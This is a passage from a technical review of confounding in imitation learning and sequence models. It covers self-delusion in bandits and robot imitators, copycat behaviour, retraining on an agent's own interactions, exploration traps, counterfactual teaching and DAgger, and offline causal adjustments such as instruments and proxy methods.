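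A less reliable expert is safer to learn from because each of its pulls gives little information about the best arm, so the learner loses little by mistaking its own pulls for the expert's. At an error rate of 0.8, the expert pulls all five arms equally often, and its pulls give no information. If the expert is perfect, the learner rules out every other arm after one pull, and if there is any noise in the feedback, no number of failures can change that conclusion.

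Vuorio and colleagues varied the randomness of the expert and of the rewards separately. They found that a learner that treats its own pulls as the expert's can match the expert only if the expert's randomness outweighs the environment's. The calculation gives the same direction, but a higher error rate than the feedback noise is not enough by itself. In the table, the expert's error rate at the threshold is between two and five times the feedback noise.

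### What early mistakes cost

Swamy and colleagues go beyond bandits with a theorem about tasks in which a hidden context is drawn at the start of an episode and then stays fixed. They study how the gap between the expert's and the learner's average reward per step changes as the episode gets longer. An early loss is acceptable if the learner eventually does as well as the expert, because a fixed loss averaged over more and more steps approaches zero.

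Their bounds depend on how well the learner matches the expert at each step t. For an on-policy learner, ε_on(t) measures the mismatch in situations the learner itself has reached. For an off-policy learner, ε_off(t) measures it in situations the expert reached. In the limit of long episodes,

on-policy: gap ≤ H · ε_on(∞)

off-policy: gap ≤ Σₜ [ε_off(t) + δ_off(t)]

Here H bounds the total reward the expert would lose in recovering from any single mistake, and δ_off(t) is the error from using the visible history in place of the hidden context. An on-policy method that compares the rewards of whole trajectories, without consulting the expert, has a bound similar to the on-policy one above but without the factor H.

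Suppose the mismatch is 0.5 at each of the first 20 steps, while the learner is still working out the context, and zero afterwards. The on-policy bound is then zero, but the off-policy bound is at least 10. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 2, and a bound of 10 guarantees nothing. A learner that starts without knowing the context will inevitably make early errors, so the off-policy sum will rarely be small.

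To conclude that an on-policy learner eventually matches the expert, Swamy and colleagues also need several assumptions:

- The history must eventually reveal whatever about the context matters for rewards and decisions.
- The available policies must include one whose mismatch with the expert tends to zero.
- Mistakes must be recoverable, so that H stays small compared with the length of the episode.
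- Training must come close to finding the best match.

The bandit meets the condition on the history if the feedback is informative and the learner keeps trying every arm. The proof therefore adds some random exploration, but with a real car a second attempt may not be possible.

Swamy and colleagues give an example in which off-policy learning fails, since a large upper bound alone does not prove that it does. A learner walks along the top of a cliff and steps off at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), after which it earns nothing. Its mismatch with the expert tends to zero, but the chance that it is still on the cliff after t steps is only 1/(t + 1), so it eventually loses almost everything the expert would have earned. The published proof adds up the probabilities of falling without accounting for the chance that the learner has already fallen, and so derives a gap that grows without limit.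 This is impossible with bounded rewards, but the qualitative conclusion still holds.

But the cliff example has no hidden context. It shows that shrinking the mismatch over time is not enough when mistakes are permanent, which is a problem of distribution shift. The evidence that hidden information causes latching comes more from the bandit and the comparison of the two posteriors than from this part of the theorem.

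### Adding history to imitators of simulated robots

If the learner lacks information, an obvious remedy is to let it see more of the past. Swamy and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots that had to run at a target speed, which changed between episodes. The expert knew the target. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the learner could see only whether it was above or below the target speed. In Ant, a four-legged robot, the learner had no information about the target until the simulation revealed it at step 200.

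For each robot, the team used behaviour cloning, an off-policy method, to train two versions of a policy on 25 expert recordings. One version received only the current state, and the other received the last five states and the four actions between them. The team also trained both versions with DAgger, an on-policy method in which the learner acts and the expert supplies the correct action for each state the learner reaches.

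On average over four training runs, behaviour cloning performed worse with history than without it on both robots. DAgger did not decline sharply with history, and eventually predicted the expert's actions more accurately with it than without it. In Ant, every method's errors fell when the target appeared at step 200, but the on-policy learners' errors fell most.

Some of DAgger's advantage over behaviour cloning may have come from having more data and a wider range of situations in it. Both methods had about the same number of training steps, but DAgger collected new trajectories during training. By the end, its dataset had grown to 205 trajectories in HalfCheetah and 250 in Ant, compared with 25 for behaviour cloning.

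Vuorio and colleagues raised a similar doubt after trying to reproduce the HalfCheetah result. When both methods had unlimited expert data, behaviour cloning did as well as DAgger. They suggested that behaviour cloning may have suffered from ordinary distribution shift in the original experiment because the dataset was small. A gap appeared only when they randomised the speed indicator 20% of the time. This fits the bandit calculation, in which feedback overcomes the misread actions only if it is accurate.

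The same gap appeared in two other tasks. In the first, a simulated lunar lander's left and right engine controls were swapped in some episodes, and only the expert knew which episodes those were. The simulation also replaced 15% of the chosen actions with random ones. The expert often fires the same engine several times in a row, so an imitator that starts with the wrong engine can treat its own mistake as a reason to keep firing it. In the second task, an Ant had to find a goal from noisy directions. In all three noisy tasks, behaviour cloning with memory did much worse than an otherwise identical learner that knew the hidden variable, while DAgger quickly approached that learner's performance.

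In Swamy and colleagues' own experiment, behaviour cloning did worse with history than without it, even though both versions used the same 25 recordings. Latching is a plausible explanation. Another is that a network with more inputs has more accidental patterns to fit when there are few recordings.

### Copying without a hidden variable

An imitator can learn to repeat its last action even when the expert had no private information. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) proposes that this happens when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the learner can easily recover past actions from the observation history. Two consecutive camera images, for example, can show what the driver just did. If a driver's action matches the previous one 95% of the time, a program that always copies the last action will be right 95% of the time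 on the recordings, but it will never start or stop at the right moment.

According to *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), such a learner has low training and validation errors but acts poorly, so the problem is not overfitting. Self-delusion produces the same symptoms but requires a different remedy. When the present observation contains everything the expert used, a good enough model with enough data could in principle learn to ignore the previous action. But when the expert used hidden information, the previous action does help predict the next one, and Ortega and colleagues stress that no amount of data or model flexibility removes the bias. Their remedy, counterfactual teaching, relies on the expert to label histories that the agent has produced.

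Some imitators that fail with a long history use their past actions too little, rather than copying them. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* on three simulated robot tasks. They trained a small network to predict each action from the one before, first on the expert's demonstrations and then on the robot's own behaviour, and compared the errors. Older policies, trained by regression to output a single best action, produced actions that were more predictable than the expert's, as latching would lead us to expect. Diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, were much less predictable than the expert, because they made too little use of their past actions.

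The remedies therefore take opposite approaches. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* trains the policy to ignore the previous action. Torne and colleagues trained diffusion policies to reconstruct their past actions as well as predict future ones, which made successive actions depend on each other nearly as the expert's do and raised success rates.

More recent work also finds several causes for the trouble with long histories. *BPP* (2026), which studies robots that need to remember key moments, reports that adding history often hurts performance and that copying past actions is only one of the misleading patterns a policy can learn. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) reports that training on a progression of context lengths, instead of one fixed length, improved results on most tasks when data were scarce.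 A better training schedule would not remove self-delusion, so at least some of the trouble has other causes. Worse performance with more history is therefore weak evidence of a hidden confounder.

### When the effect disappears

Self-delusion does little harm when the agent's observations reveal the hidden variable. Ortega and colleagues expect this in many practical settings, because observations are often rich enough to identify the task. In the five-armed bandit, suppose the feedback were 99% reliable. After one failed pull, the agent's belief that the arm is best would fall from 0.20 to about 0.015 if it treated the pull as the expert's, and to about 0.003 if it treated the pull as an intervention. Either way, the agent would have good reason to try another arm.

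Observations can also make up for missing information gradually. Swamy describes a learner driving a car whose sensors miss a stop sign. If the other cars slow down, the learner can infer that it should too. This works only if the learner gets that evidence before it has concluded otherwise from its own actions, and if the evidence is strong enough to outweigh those actions.

The analysis also depends on how long the hidden variable lasts. In the bandit and in the theorem, it stays fixed for a whole episode, so a misread action can distort every later decision. If the hidden variable is a memoryless confounder, drawn afresh at each step, earlier actions give no information about its present value, and the agent has no false belief to carry forward. The agent can still misjudge the result of its current action, as in the treatment example, and it cannot learn the hidden value from history.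 Many real tasks fall between these cases. Vuorio and colleagues give the example of a long drive in which hidden factors affect short sections of the road, so a mistaken belief might last for one section and be irrelevant in the next.

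## Why training on the agent's own interactions removes the bias

The expert used a hidden variable to choose the actions in the original records. When the agent acts for itself, it produces new records in which it chose the actions without that variable. In an appendix to their paper, Douglas and colleagues show that a model retrained on these new records learns the effects of imposing an action.

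### How the weights change

Take a single decision. The environment draws a hidden value u with probability P(u), the expert sees it and takes action a with probability π(a | u), and a new state s follows with probability τ(s | a, u). A model trained only on the actions and the states that follow learns

Q(s | a) = Σᵤ τ(s | a, u) · P(u) · π(a | u) / P(a)

By Bayes' rule, everything after τ equals P(u | a), so this is the familiar conditional prediction.

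Now the model acts. It samples actions at the expert's overall rate P(a), but it can't see u, so it takes action a with the same probability whatever u is. Putting P(a) in place of π(a | u) cancels the denominator and leaves

Σᵤ τ(s | a, u) · P(u)

which is P(s | do(a)). Ordinary training on the new records, with the same loss function as before, therefore arrives at the interventional prediction. The program needs no causal graph and never has to observe u.

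The appendix contains a slip in its claim that the new data "exhibits confounding precisely because a and o are independent", where o is the paper's symbol for the hidden variable. Independence removes confounding, and the formula that follows in the appendix is the unconfounded one.

In the treatment example, the doctors gave the drug to half of all patients, so a program that imitates them without seeing severity gives it to a random half. Among its first 1,000 patients, the expected counts are:

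| | Given the drug | Of these, recovered | Not given the drug | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 250 | 100 | 250 | 50 |
| Mild | 250 | 225 | 250 | 200 |
| All | 500 | 325 | 500 | 250 |

The charts still omit severity, but the bottom row now gives recovery rates of 0.65 and 0.50, which are the correct ones.

The same cancellation works over a longer history h. When the agent acts, the joint probability of a hidden value u and a history h is P(u) times the probabilities of the agent's actions and the environment's responses. The agent's action probabilities depend only on h, so they are the same for every u and cancel out of P(u | h), leaving the update that treats past actions as interventions. In the five-armed bandit, when the expert pulls an arm, gets no reward and pulls it again, the second pull is rewarded 62.5% of the time, because the arm the expert returns to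 is usually the best one. When an agent that began with a random pull does the same, the second pull is rewarded 29% of the time. A model retrained on the agent's games will learn the lower figure, which removes the reason for latching.

### What the new records must contain

The states in the new records must come from the environment. If the program instead writes its own charts, choosing a treatment and then sampling the result from its own predictions, 45% of the patients in them recover with the drug and 74% without it. These are the rates it already predicted, so retraining on the charts doesn't correct them. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about language models, which relearn their own delusions if their output goes into the corpus for their next round of training. A simulator fitted to the confounded records has the same defect, however many episodes it generates. A simulator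 built from independent knowledge of the disease could work if it draws severity at the right rate and responds to treatment as real patients do.

The hidden variable must also be independent of the agent's choice. Douglas and colleagues ask for a guarantee that it "has been randomised" before the agent acts. If a doctor could override the program for patients who looked worse, the treatment patients received would again depend on severity.

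Finally, the agent has to try every action that matters, since its new records contain outcomes only for the actions it took.

The new records must also outweigh the old ones in retraining. If the program pools its patients with the doctors' 1,000 charts, each estimate averages a biased rate and a correct one. After 1,000 new patients assigned at random, the pooled rates are 0.55 with the drug and 0.62 without it, so the ranking is still wrong. It becomes correct only after about 970 new patients on each treatment, or about 1,940 in all, nearly twice the number in the charts. A program that recorded who chose each treatment could keep the two kinds of evidence separate. Ortega and colleagues similarly advise treating an observed action and the same action imposed by the agent as two different symbols.

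### The padlock experiment

Douglas and colleagues tested the argument on a simulated padlock with 15 two-way switches. Each game starts with the switches in random positions. The player flips one per turn, and the lock opens when the switches match a secret code. The code's first ten digits are the same in every game, while the last five change at random. The recorded experts knew the whole code and always opened the lock within 15 flips. A model can learn the first ten digits from the experts' games, but the last five are a hidden variable.

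The team trained a small transformer, the type of network used for language models, on sequences that gave the starting positions, the expert's flips and a symbol for success. They then let the model play, marked its games as failures when the lock stayed shut, and trained it further on them. For comparison, they trained another model from scratch on random flips, for as many steps as the first model's two stages combined. To choose moves, they put a success symbol at the start of the sequence and let the model continue it.

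Their delusion measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predicted probability that the lock will open and the true probability. It applies the idea behind λ to outcomes instead of actions.

| Training | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then the model's own games | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Random flips only | not reported | 0.05% |

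The first delusion score is the natural logarithm of 4, the score a model would get if it were certain of success and the true chance were one in four. Douglas and colleagues explain the error with a smaller lock that has three hidden digits. Suppose all three switches start in the off position and the player flips each of them once. The player has then tried four of the eight combinations, but the model is almost certain that the lock will open, because an expert would have flipped all three only if the code required it. An expert could have made the same flips, so the model's mistake does not come from an unfamiliar situation. The fall in the delusion score is therefore fairly direct evidence that fine-tuning removed confounding.

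Fine-tuning hardly improved play. The published percentages match 1,667 and 1,746 successes in 10,240 games, and chance could explain the difference if those were the counts. A player who sets the ten known switches correctly and then flips each of the other five once tries 6 of the 32 remaining combinations and opens the lock 18.75% of the time. Both models scored slightly below this. To do much better, a player must flip some switches more than once. The right sequence of 31 flips would try all 32 combinations. Douglas and colleagues expected the fine-tuned model to find better strategies because it had seen failures. But it learned from its less accurate predecessor's games, and those games probably included few systematic searches.

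Nearly all the model's skill came from the expert records. Fifteen random flips reach at most 16 of the 32,768 combinations of a 15-switch lock, or 0.05%, so the model trained on random flips did no better than blind guessing. Douglas and colleagues see this as an argument for the two-stage recipe, because removing the delusion should take little interaction. One toy game with one round of fine-tuning cannot show how much interaction other tasks would need.

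### The exploration trap

Better predictions help only if they cover the actions the program has misjudged. In the treatment example, a greedy program always picks the treatment with the higher estimate and adds each new result to the doctors' charts. It starts with estimates of 0.74 for withholding the drug and 0.45 for prescribing it, so it withholds the drug. Half of its patients recover, so after n patients its estimate for withholding the drug is (370 + 0.5n)/(500 + n) on average.

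| New patients | Estimate without the drug | Estimate with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 500 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 2,000 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

The first estimate approaches its true value of 0.50, which is still above the recorded 0.45 for the drug. The chance that random variation will push it below 0.45 is less than one in a trillion trillion. The program therefore never prescribes the drug, and its estimate for the drug stays at 0.45 although the true recovery rate is 0.65. Interaction has corrected the estimate for the treatment the program uses, but every patient's chance of recovery is still 15 percentage points lower than it would be with the drug.

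Whether a greedy program corrects the bias depends on the bias's direction. If the records make a poor action look good, the program tries it, gets worse results than expected, and switches to another action. If they make a good action look bad, the program tries it only if the alternatives turn out to be worse than the good action's recorded value. For example, if the charts had shown a recovery rate of 0.55 with the drug, the program's estimate for no drug would eventually have fallen below 0.55, and it would have tried the drug.

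Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) define the general form of this trap in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*. A *decoy* is a possible set of average rewards that gives the correct value for one inferior action but wrongly makes that action the best. Here, the decoy is 0.50 without the drug and 0.45 with it. Once a greedy program's estimates match the decoy, the results of its own choices are consistent with those estimates. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo prove that, for a finite set of possible reward patterns, greedy learning can get stuck forever exactly when the set contains a decoy.

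Their theorem shows that, even when the starting data has no confounding, a program can get stuck because of unlucky early results, with a probability that is positive but may be very small. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) had earlier given the first general results on such failures, and *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) notes that they can remain likely even when the greedy algorithm starts with many samples. Confounded records can create a decoy without bad luck. In the treatment example, unbiased charts would almost certainly put the drug ahead, while adding more confounded charts makes the trap more certain.

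Some problems contain no decoy. For example, if the program knew that the two recovery rates add up to 1.15, it could work out that one is 0.65 after learning that the other is 0.50. Slivkins and colleagues also find that greedy learning can succeed when cases vary enough and a simple formula, such as a linear one, links them. The drug might then look better for some patients, and their results would inform the estimates for the rest.

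Otherwise, the program has to try actions that look inferior, which in the clinic means prescribing a drug that the old charts associate with lower recovery. Suppose it gives the drug to a random 5% of patients and still pools the results with those charts. The drug's average recovery rate will overtake the other treatment's after about 5,500 patients, about 275 of them on the drug. If the program relied only on its own results, 100 patients on the drug would be enough to estimate the drug's recovery rate with a standard error below five percentage points, a third of the true difference between the treatments.

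### When the hidden variable is who was acting

Douglas and colleagues describe a related error, *predictor-policy incoherence*, that affects models conditioned on success. A sequence model learns from players of varying skill, so each move is evidence about who is playing and how well that player will continue. When the model itself plays, it may avoid a good opening because most of the players who chose it went on to make mistakes.

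Their example is a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best strategy. A sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next, and all other sequences lose.

Suppose the recorded players chose at random. Those who started with a diamond won a quarter of their games, and those who started with a heart won half. Among the winners, one third started with a diamond, so a model conditioned on winning opens with a diamond only one third of the time. But when it opens with a diamond, it always plays two more, because every winner who opened that way did so. The model undervalues the diamond opening because its prediction is based on the random players' later moves instead of its own.

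The model now plays games itself and is retrained on the ones it wins. In its first games, a diamond opening always wins and a heart opening still wins half the time, so the odds of a diamond opening double in each later round.

| Player | Chance of opening with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model trained on their wins | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
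| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues describe this as confounding by a hidden policy, but it can occur without a hidden cause. In the card game, all the recorded players follow the same random policy, and the records are complete. They correctly show that a diamond opening leads to a win a quarter of the time when random moves follow. The error comes from changing the later moves while keeping the old prediction for the first move. Q-learning avoids this error by valuing each move as if the best available moves will follow, and it would find the three diamonds from the random players' records alone. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) similarly notes that cloning actions conditioned on a goal does not converge to the best policy, particularly when the data are poor.

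Correcting the error from confounding therefore requires real outcomes, while training in simulation can also remove incoherence if the simulator's predictions are correct.

### The convergence theorem

Douglas and colleagues write one round of retraining as an operator G that turns a policy π into the probabilities of its actions in successful episodes:

G(π)(a | s) = P(a | s, success) = π(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s)

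Here Q(s, a) is the chance of success after taking action a in state s and then following π, and V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's actions. The second equality is Bayes' rule. By their theorem, applying G repeatedly leads to an optimal policy, and the *incoherence*, the sum over states of the divergence between G(π) and π, falls to zero.

For a single decision, k rounds of training multiply each action's initial probability by its chance of success to the power k, so the best action's share approaches 1 as k grows. Equally good actions keep their initial proportions relative to each other. For longer tasks, the proof works backwards from the last decision, which settles first. Each action's chance of success at the decision before it then becomes stable.

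The theorem assumes finite sets of states and actions, a fixed number of steps, and a success-or-failure reward that depends only on the final state and action. The agent must see the whole state, and the starting policy must give every action a nonzero probability in every state. The new probabilities must also be computed exactly in each round, which in practice would take unlimited data and a perfectly fitted model.

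The published proof has a gap, since it defines the best actions as fixed sequences, whereas the best next action may depend on which state chance has produced. An earlier result supports the conclusion. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, studied the same update for general positive rewards and proved that it converges when a program can represent any policy exactly. They also showed why no round makes the policy worse. Using the new probabilities for one decision and the old policy afterwards changes the value of a state by

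Var(Q) / V(s)

where the variance is over the actions of the old policy. It can't be negative, and it is zero only when all the actions the policy takes are equally good.

In the treatment example, this kind of retraining can recover from confounded records. If each patient is a new case, averaging over severity leaves an ordinary one-step problem. A program trained on the doctors' successful cases prescribes the drug 38% of the time. Each round with real patients then multiplies the odds of prescribing it by 0.65/0.50 = 1.3, so the share rises to 44%, 51%, 57% and, after ten rounds, 89%. The program avoids the greedy program's trap because it still prescribes the drug to some patients in every round. If the outcomes came from a simulator fitted to the doctors' charts, each round would instead multiply the odds by 0.45/0.74, and the share would be below 1% after ten rounds. Progress can be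 slow even with real outcomes. If two treatments had recovery rates of 0.65 and 0.64, doubling the odds in favour of the better one would take about 45 rounds.

Roboticists use a similar loop. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) describes a procedure with 20 rounds of 20 attempts each. After every round, the robot's policy trains on its successful attempts so far and on the original expert demonstrations. The theorem does not cover this version, because each round of training uses data from earlier policies and from the expert.

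It also does not cover a popular method for agents with several possible goals. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019) labels each attempt with whatever goal the agent happened to reach, then trains on the attempt as if an expert had made it. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample with two goals and two actions. Each action reaches its matching goal with probability 0.6 and the other goal otherwise, so the best policy always picks the matching action. But relabelling mixes attempts made for both goals, so an agent that starts with the best policy picks the matching action only 60% of the time after one round of training. Its success rate falls from 0.60 to 0.52 and stays there. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*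 (Štrupl, 2025) derives estimates of how convergence depends on the environment's transition probabilities.

### Tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested whether retraining reduces incoherence in tic-tac-toe. They trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on winning and let it play an opponent that moved at random. They then fine-tuned it twice, each time on 10,000 of its own games. They scored a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, and averaged the results over four repetitions.

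| Model conditioned on winning | Score moving first | Score moving second | Divergence moving first | Divergence moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.713 | 0.615 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.823 | 0.678 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.833 | 0.683 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The model also got better at moving second, even though it moved first in every fine-tuning game. Without conditioning on a win, however, its score rose from 0.573 to 0.768 when it moved first but fell slightly, from 0.333 to 0.318, when it moved second.

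The last two columns show the estimated divergence between the model's moves with and without conditioning on a win, which is the paper's measure of incoherence. Incoherence fell after the first round and rose again after the second. When the model moved first, it ended higher than it began. The theorem guarantees a decline only in the limit, so this result is consistent with it. In the card game, the contribution of the first card also rises from 0.057 to 0.059 before it falls. But because incoherence did not decline steadily while play improved, the experiment gives little evidence that reduced incoherence caused the improvement, and training a model on its own wins can improve play for other reasons.

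### Asking an expert about the agent's situation

The methods so far learn from outcomes. Ortega and colleagues use an expert who knows the hidden variable and can answer questions during training. Their procedure, *counterfactual teaching*, works as follows:

1. The environment draws a hidden value θ and reveals it to the expert but not to the agent.
2. The agent predicts what the expert would do, samples an action from that prediction and carries it out.
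3. The expert states what they would have done, and the agent receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that answer.
4. Training discards the expert's answer, and the environment responds to the agent's action.

Training penalizes the agent only for giving the expert's answer a low probability, not for the action it took. The agent's own action enters the history as a fixed input, and training must not backpropagate through it. At the same time, the agent learns to predict the environment's responses in the usual way, which Ortega and colleagues call *factual teaching*.

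The procedure works because the agent's choices create the histories, but the expert, who knows θ, supplies the labels. In the treatment example, some patients did not recover after the program withheld the drug at the first visit. Doctors who can see severity will recommend the drug for 74% of these patients, so the program learns this figure instead of the 35% it reached by treating its own decision as a doctor's. Ortega and colleagues prove that, for an agent that can represent the correct probabilities, the penalty is smallest when the agent's predictions match the expert's action probabilities given past observations and past actions treated as interventions.

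Counterfactual teaching is designed to reproduce the expert's behaviour, so it doesn't correct the expert's mistakes or make up for what the agent can't see. At a first visit, the program would still prescribe the drug half the time, and 57.5% of patients would recover, compared with 59.5% under the doctors and 65% if everyone received the drug.

The procedure resembles DAgger, the on-policy method from the robot experiments. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger and tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. According to the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), each training cycle adds the expert's new labels to the original expert records, and in early rounds control switches at random between the expert and the learner for safety.

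Ortega and colleagues point out that DAgger and counterfactual teaching have different purposes. DAgger addresses distribution shift, and its advantage over ordinary imitation shrinks as the learner gets closer to predicting the expert exactly. When there is a hidden variable, labels on the agent's own histories are still necessary even if the learner predicts the expert exactly. Swamy and colleagues note that counterfactual teaching with the logarithmic penalty is equivalent to FORWARD, an earlier imitation algorithm that also uses an interactive expert.

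DAgger's practical compromises can reintroduce some confounding. Its dataset keeps the original expert games, and when control switches at random between the expert and the learner, some actions in the mixed histories still reflect the expert's private information. The learner will draw some wrong inferences from these histories if its input doesn't show who chose each action. This effect should shrink as the learner takes more of the actions and its own histories come to make up most of the data.

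*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) reports that constant switching also makes it hard for people to give useful corrections, because the robot's movements oscillate. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the expert takes over when the situation looks unsafe and returns control afterwards. This may be easier for the expert, but if the decision to intervene depends on something the robot can't sense, the takeover is evidence about the hidden variable. The robot should learn from that evidence, but must not draw the same conclusion from its own actions.

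A fixed set of demonstrations cannot replace the interactive expert. If the agent chooses a different action from the one in a recorded game, the rest of that game no longer shows what would happen next or what the expert would advise. Switching to another recorded game that begins with the agent's action doesn't help, because the hidden value may have been different in that game. Ortega and colleagues stress that this problem remains even if the dataset contains every possible sequence of actions and observations. They conclude that learning to act from demonstrations alone requires assumptions about the confounding variable, but they leave open how to build those assumptions into training.

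## What can be recovered without interaction

Ortega and colleagues left open which assumptions about a hidden variable would let an agent learn from records alone. Reinforcement learning researchers have borrowed several such assumptions from statistics and economics. Some determine the effect of each action exactly, which statisticians call *identification*. Weaker ones only limit the effect to a range, and a cautious agent can then choose the action whose worst possible outcome is best.

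### Adjusting for recorded causes

In the simplest case, the confounder was recorded. If the doctors in the treatment example had written down severity, the program could average each treatment's recovery rates for severe and mild patients, weighted by each group's share of the whole population. This would give the correct recovery rate for each treatment. Pearl's *back-door criterion* gives the conditions for adjusting in this way for a set of recorded causes z. The action and the outcome must be independent given z once we delete the arrows leaving the action from the causal graph, and z must not include consequences of the action. Each treatment must also occur at every level of z. If the doctors gave the drug to every severe patient, there would be no data on how severe patients fare without it.

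Adjusting for a variable that is only correlated with the missing cause is not enough to remove the bias. Suppose the charts include a nurse's score, which is high for 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones. The doctors ignore it because they can see severity directly. Adjusting for the score gives recovery rates of about 0.53 with the drug and 0.65 without it. These are closer to the truth than the unadjusted rates of 0.45 and 0.74, but the drug still looks harmful because, among patients with the same score, the treated ones are still sicker.

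A recorded intermediate step between the action and the outcome can help when the confounders were not recorded. In *front-door adjustment*, the program estimates the action's effect on the step and the step's effect on the outcome, then combines them. This requires that the action affect the outcome only through the step and that the hidden variable not influence the step directly. The pendulum experiment of Zhu and colleagues fits this pattern, with the force that the machine executed as the intermediate step.

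### Instruments

An *instrument* is a recorded variable that influences the action, is unrelated to the hidden variable and affects the outcome only through the action. Suppose the clinic's software reminds doctors about the drug on randomly chosen days. On those days they prescribe it to 100% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, instead of 90% and 10%. The share of patients on the drug rises from 50% to 60%, and the recovery rate rises from 59.5% to 61%. If the reminder has no other effect, the extra prescriptions must have caused the extra recoveries:

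(0.610 − 0.595) / (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.15

This is the drug's true effect, and the calculation never uses severity.

The calculation gives the correct average effect across all patients because the reminder changes prescribing by the same amount for severe and mild patients. If the reminder changed prescribing in only one group, the calculation would give the drug's effect on that group, which is 0.10 for mild patients and 0.20 for severe ones. To learn the average effect, we must also assume that either the drug's effect or the doctors' response to the reminder does not vary with severity.

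The reminder would be a bad instrument if it also prompted doctors to monitor patients more closely, or if it appeared more often when the clinic had sicker patients. Even a good instrument gives noisy estimates when it changes few decisions, because the calculation divides by a small number. With 10,000 patients, half of them seen on reminder days, the standard error would be about 0.10, ten times that of the misleading direct comparison.

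*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to long sequences in which every decision has its own instrument. The paper derives two ways to compute a policy's long-run reward from the records. One estimates a value function, and the other reweights the records to resemble what the new policy would produce. Both add pessimism to account for limited data. With N trajectories of T decisions each, the learned policy's shortfall from the best candidate shrinks roughly in proportion to log(NT)/√(NT), so longer records help, as do more patients. The value-based method needs the records to cover only the situations the best policy would reach, while the reweighting method needs them to cover those that any candidate would reach.

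Both methods assume a memoryless confounder, which excludes lasting conditions such as frailty. A perfectly random reminder would not satisfy the assumption.

### Proxies

Proxy methods, which statisticians call *proximal* methods, can handle hidden variables that persist. They need two recorded variables, called proxies, that carry information about the hidden one. The first proxy must be independent of the action given the hidden variable, and the second must be independent of the outcome and the first proxy given the hidden variable and the action.

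In the treatment example, the nurse's score can be the first proxy. For the second, suppose the charts show whether each patient had a relapse the month before, which happened to 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. Among patients of the same severity, the earlier relapse has no bearing on the score or on recovery. The expected counts for the 500 patients who got the drug are:

| Relapse the month before | Patients | High score | Low score | Recovered |
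|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 370 | 325 | 45 | 153 |
| No | 130 | 85 | 45 | 72 |

The program now looks for two numbers, one for each score, that reproduce the recoveries in both rows:

325 · h(high) + 45 · h(low) = 153

85 · h(high) + 45 · h(low) = 72

The solution is h(high) = 0.3375 and h(low) = 0.9625. Half of all patients have a high score, so the estimated recovery rate if everyone took the drug is the average of the two numbers, 0.65. The same steps for the untreated patients give 0.50.

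The function h is a *bridge function*. The two rows contain different mixtures of severe and mild patients, so a function that matches the recovery rates in both rows must also match the rates for severe and mild patients separately. Those two rates stay the same when someone else chooses the treatment. Averaging h over all patients therefore gives the effect of imposing the drug without identifying who was severely ill.

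The proxies must distinguish all the values of the hidden variable, a condition called *completeness*. If earlier relapses were equally common in severe and mild patients, the two rows would have the same proportions and give the same equation. When the rows are nearly alike, small sampling errors cause large errors in h. If severity had three levels with unrelated recovery rates, a score with two values could not match all of them. The calculation will also go wrong if the doctors consult the nurse's score, or if an earlier relapse itself makes recovery less likely. Neither problem would show up in the table, because two equations in two unknowns nearly always have a solution.

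*Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to continuous actions, such as doses, and to sequences with no fixed end. The previous observation and action serve as one proxy, so the records need only one additional variable. The team suggests using the hospital that gave the treatment or a measurement that became available only afterwards. In a simulation with 100 trajectories of 50 steps, the best version of their method learned a policy worth 1.77. CQL's policy was worth 0.36 without the proxy and 1.29 when CQL treated the proxy as part of the state. CQL with the proxy reached 1.41 with only 25 trajectories of 25 steps, so more data did not help it. The team built the simulation to satisfy the method's assumptions, so these results don't show how well the method works when those assumptions fail.

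Venkatesh and Malikopoulos use past and present observations as proxies to correct the reward in a learned model of the environment. They don't correct the transition probabilities, which stay biased. In a simulated intensive-care task, the policy from their model earned about 1.4% more reward than one from an uncorrected model.

This small gain does little to support the theory, because the task cannot meet the theory's main condition. The method needs an invertible, and therefore square, matrix that links the previous observation to the full state, including the hidden part. The simulated patients have four recorded levels of illness and two hidden risk profiles, so there are eight full states but only four possible observations, and the matrix is not square.

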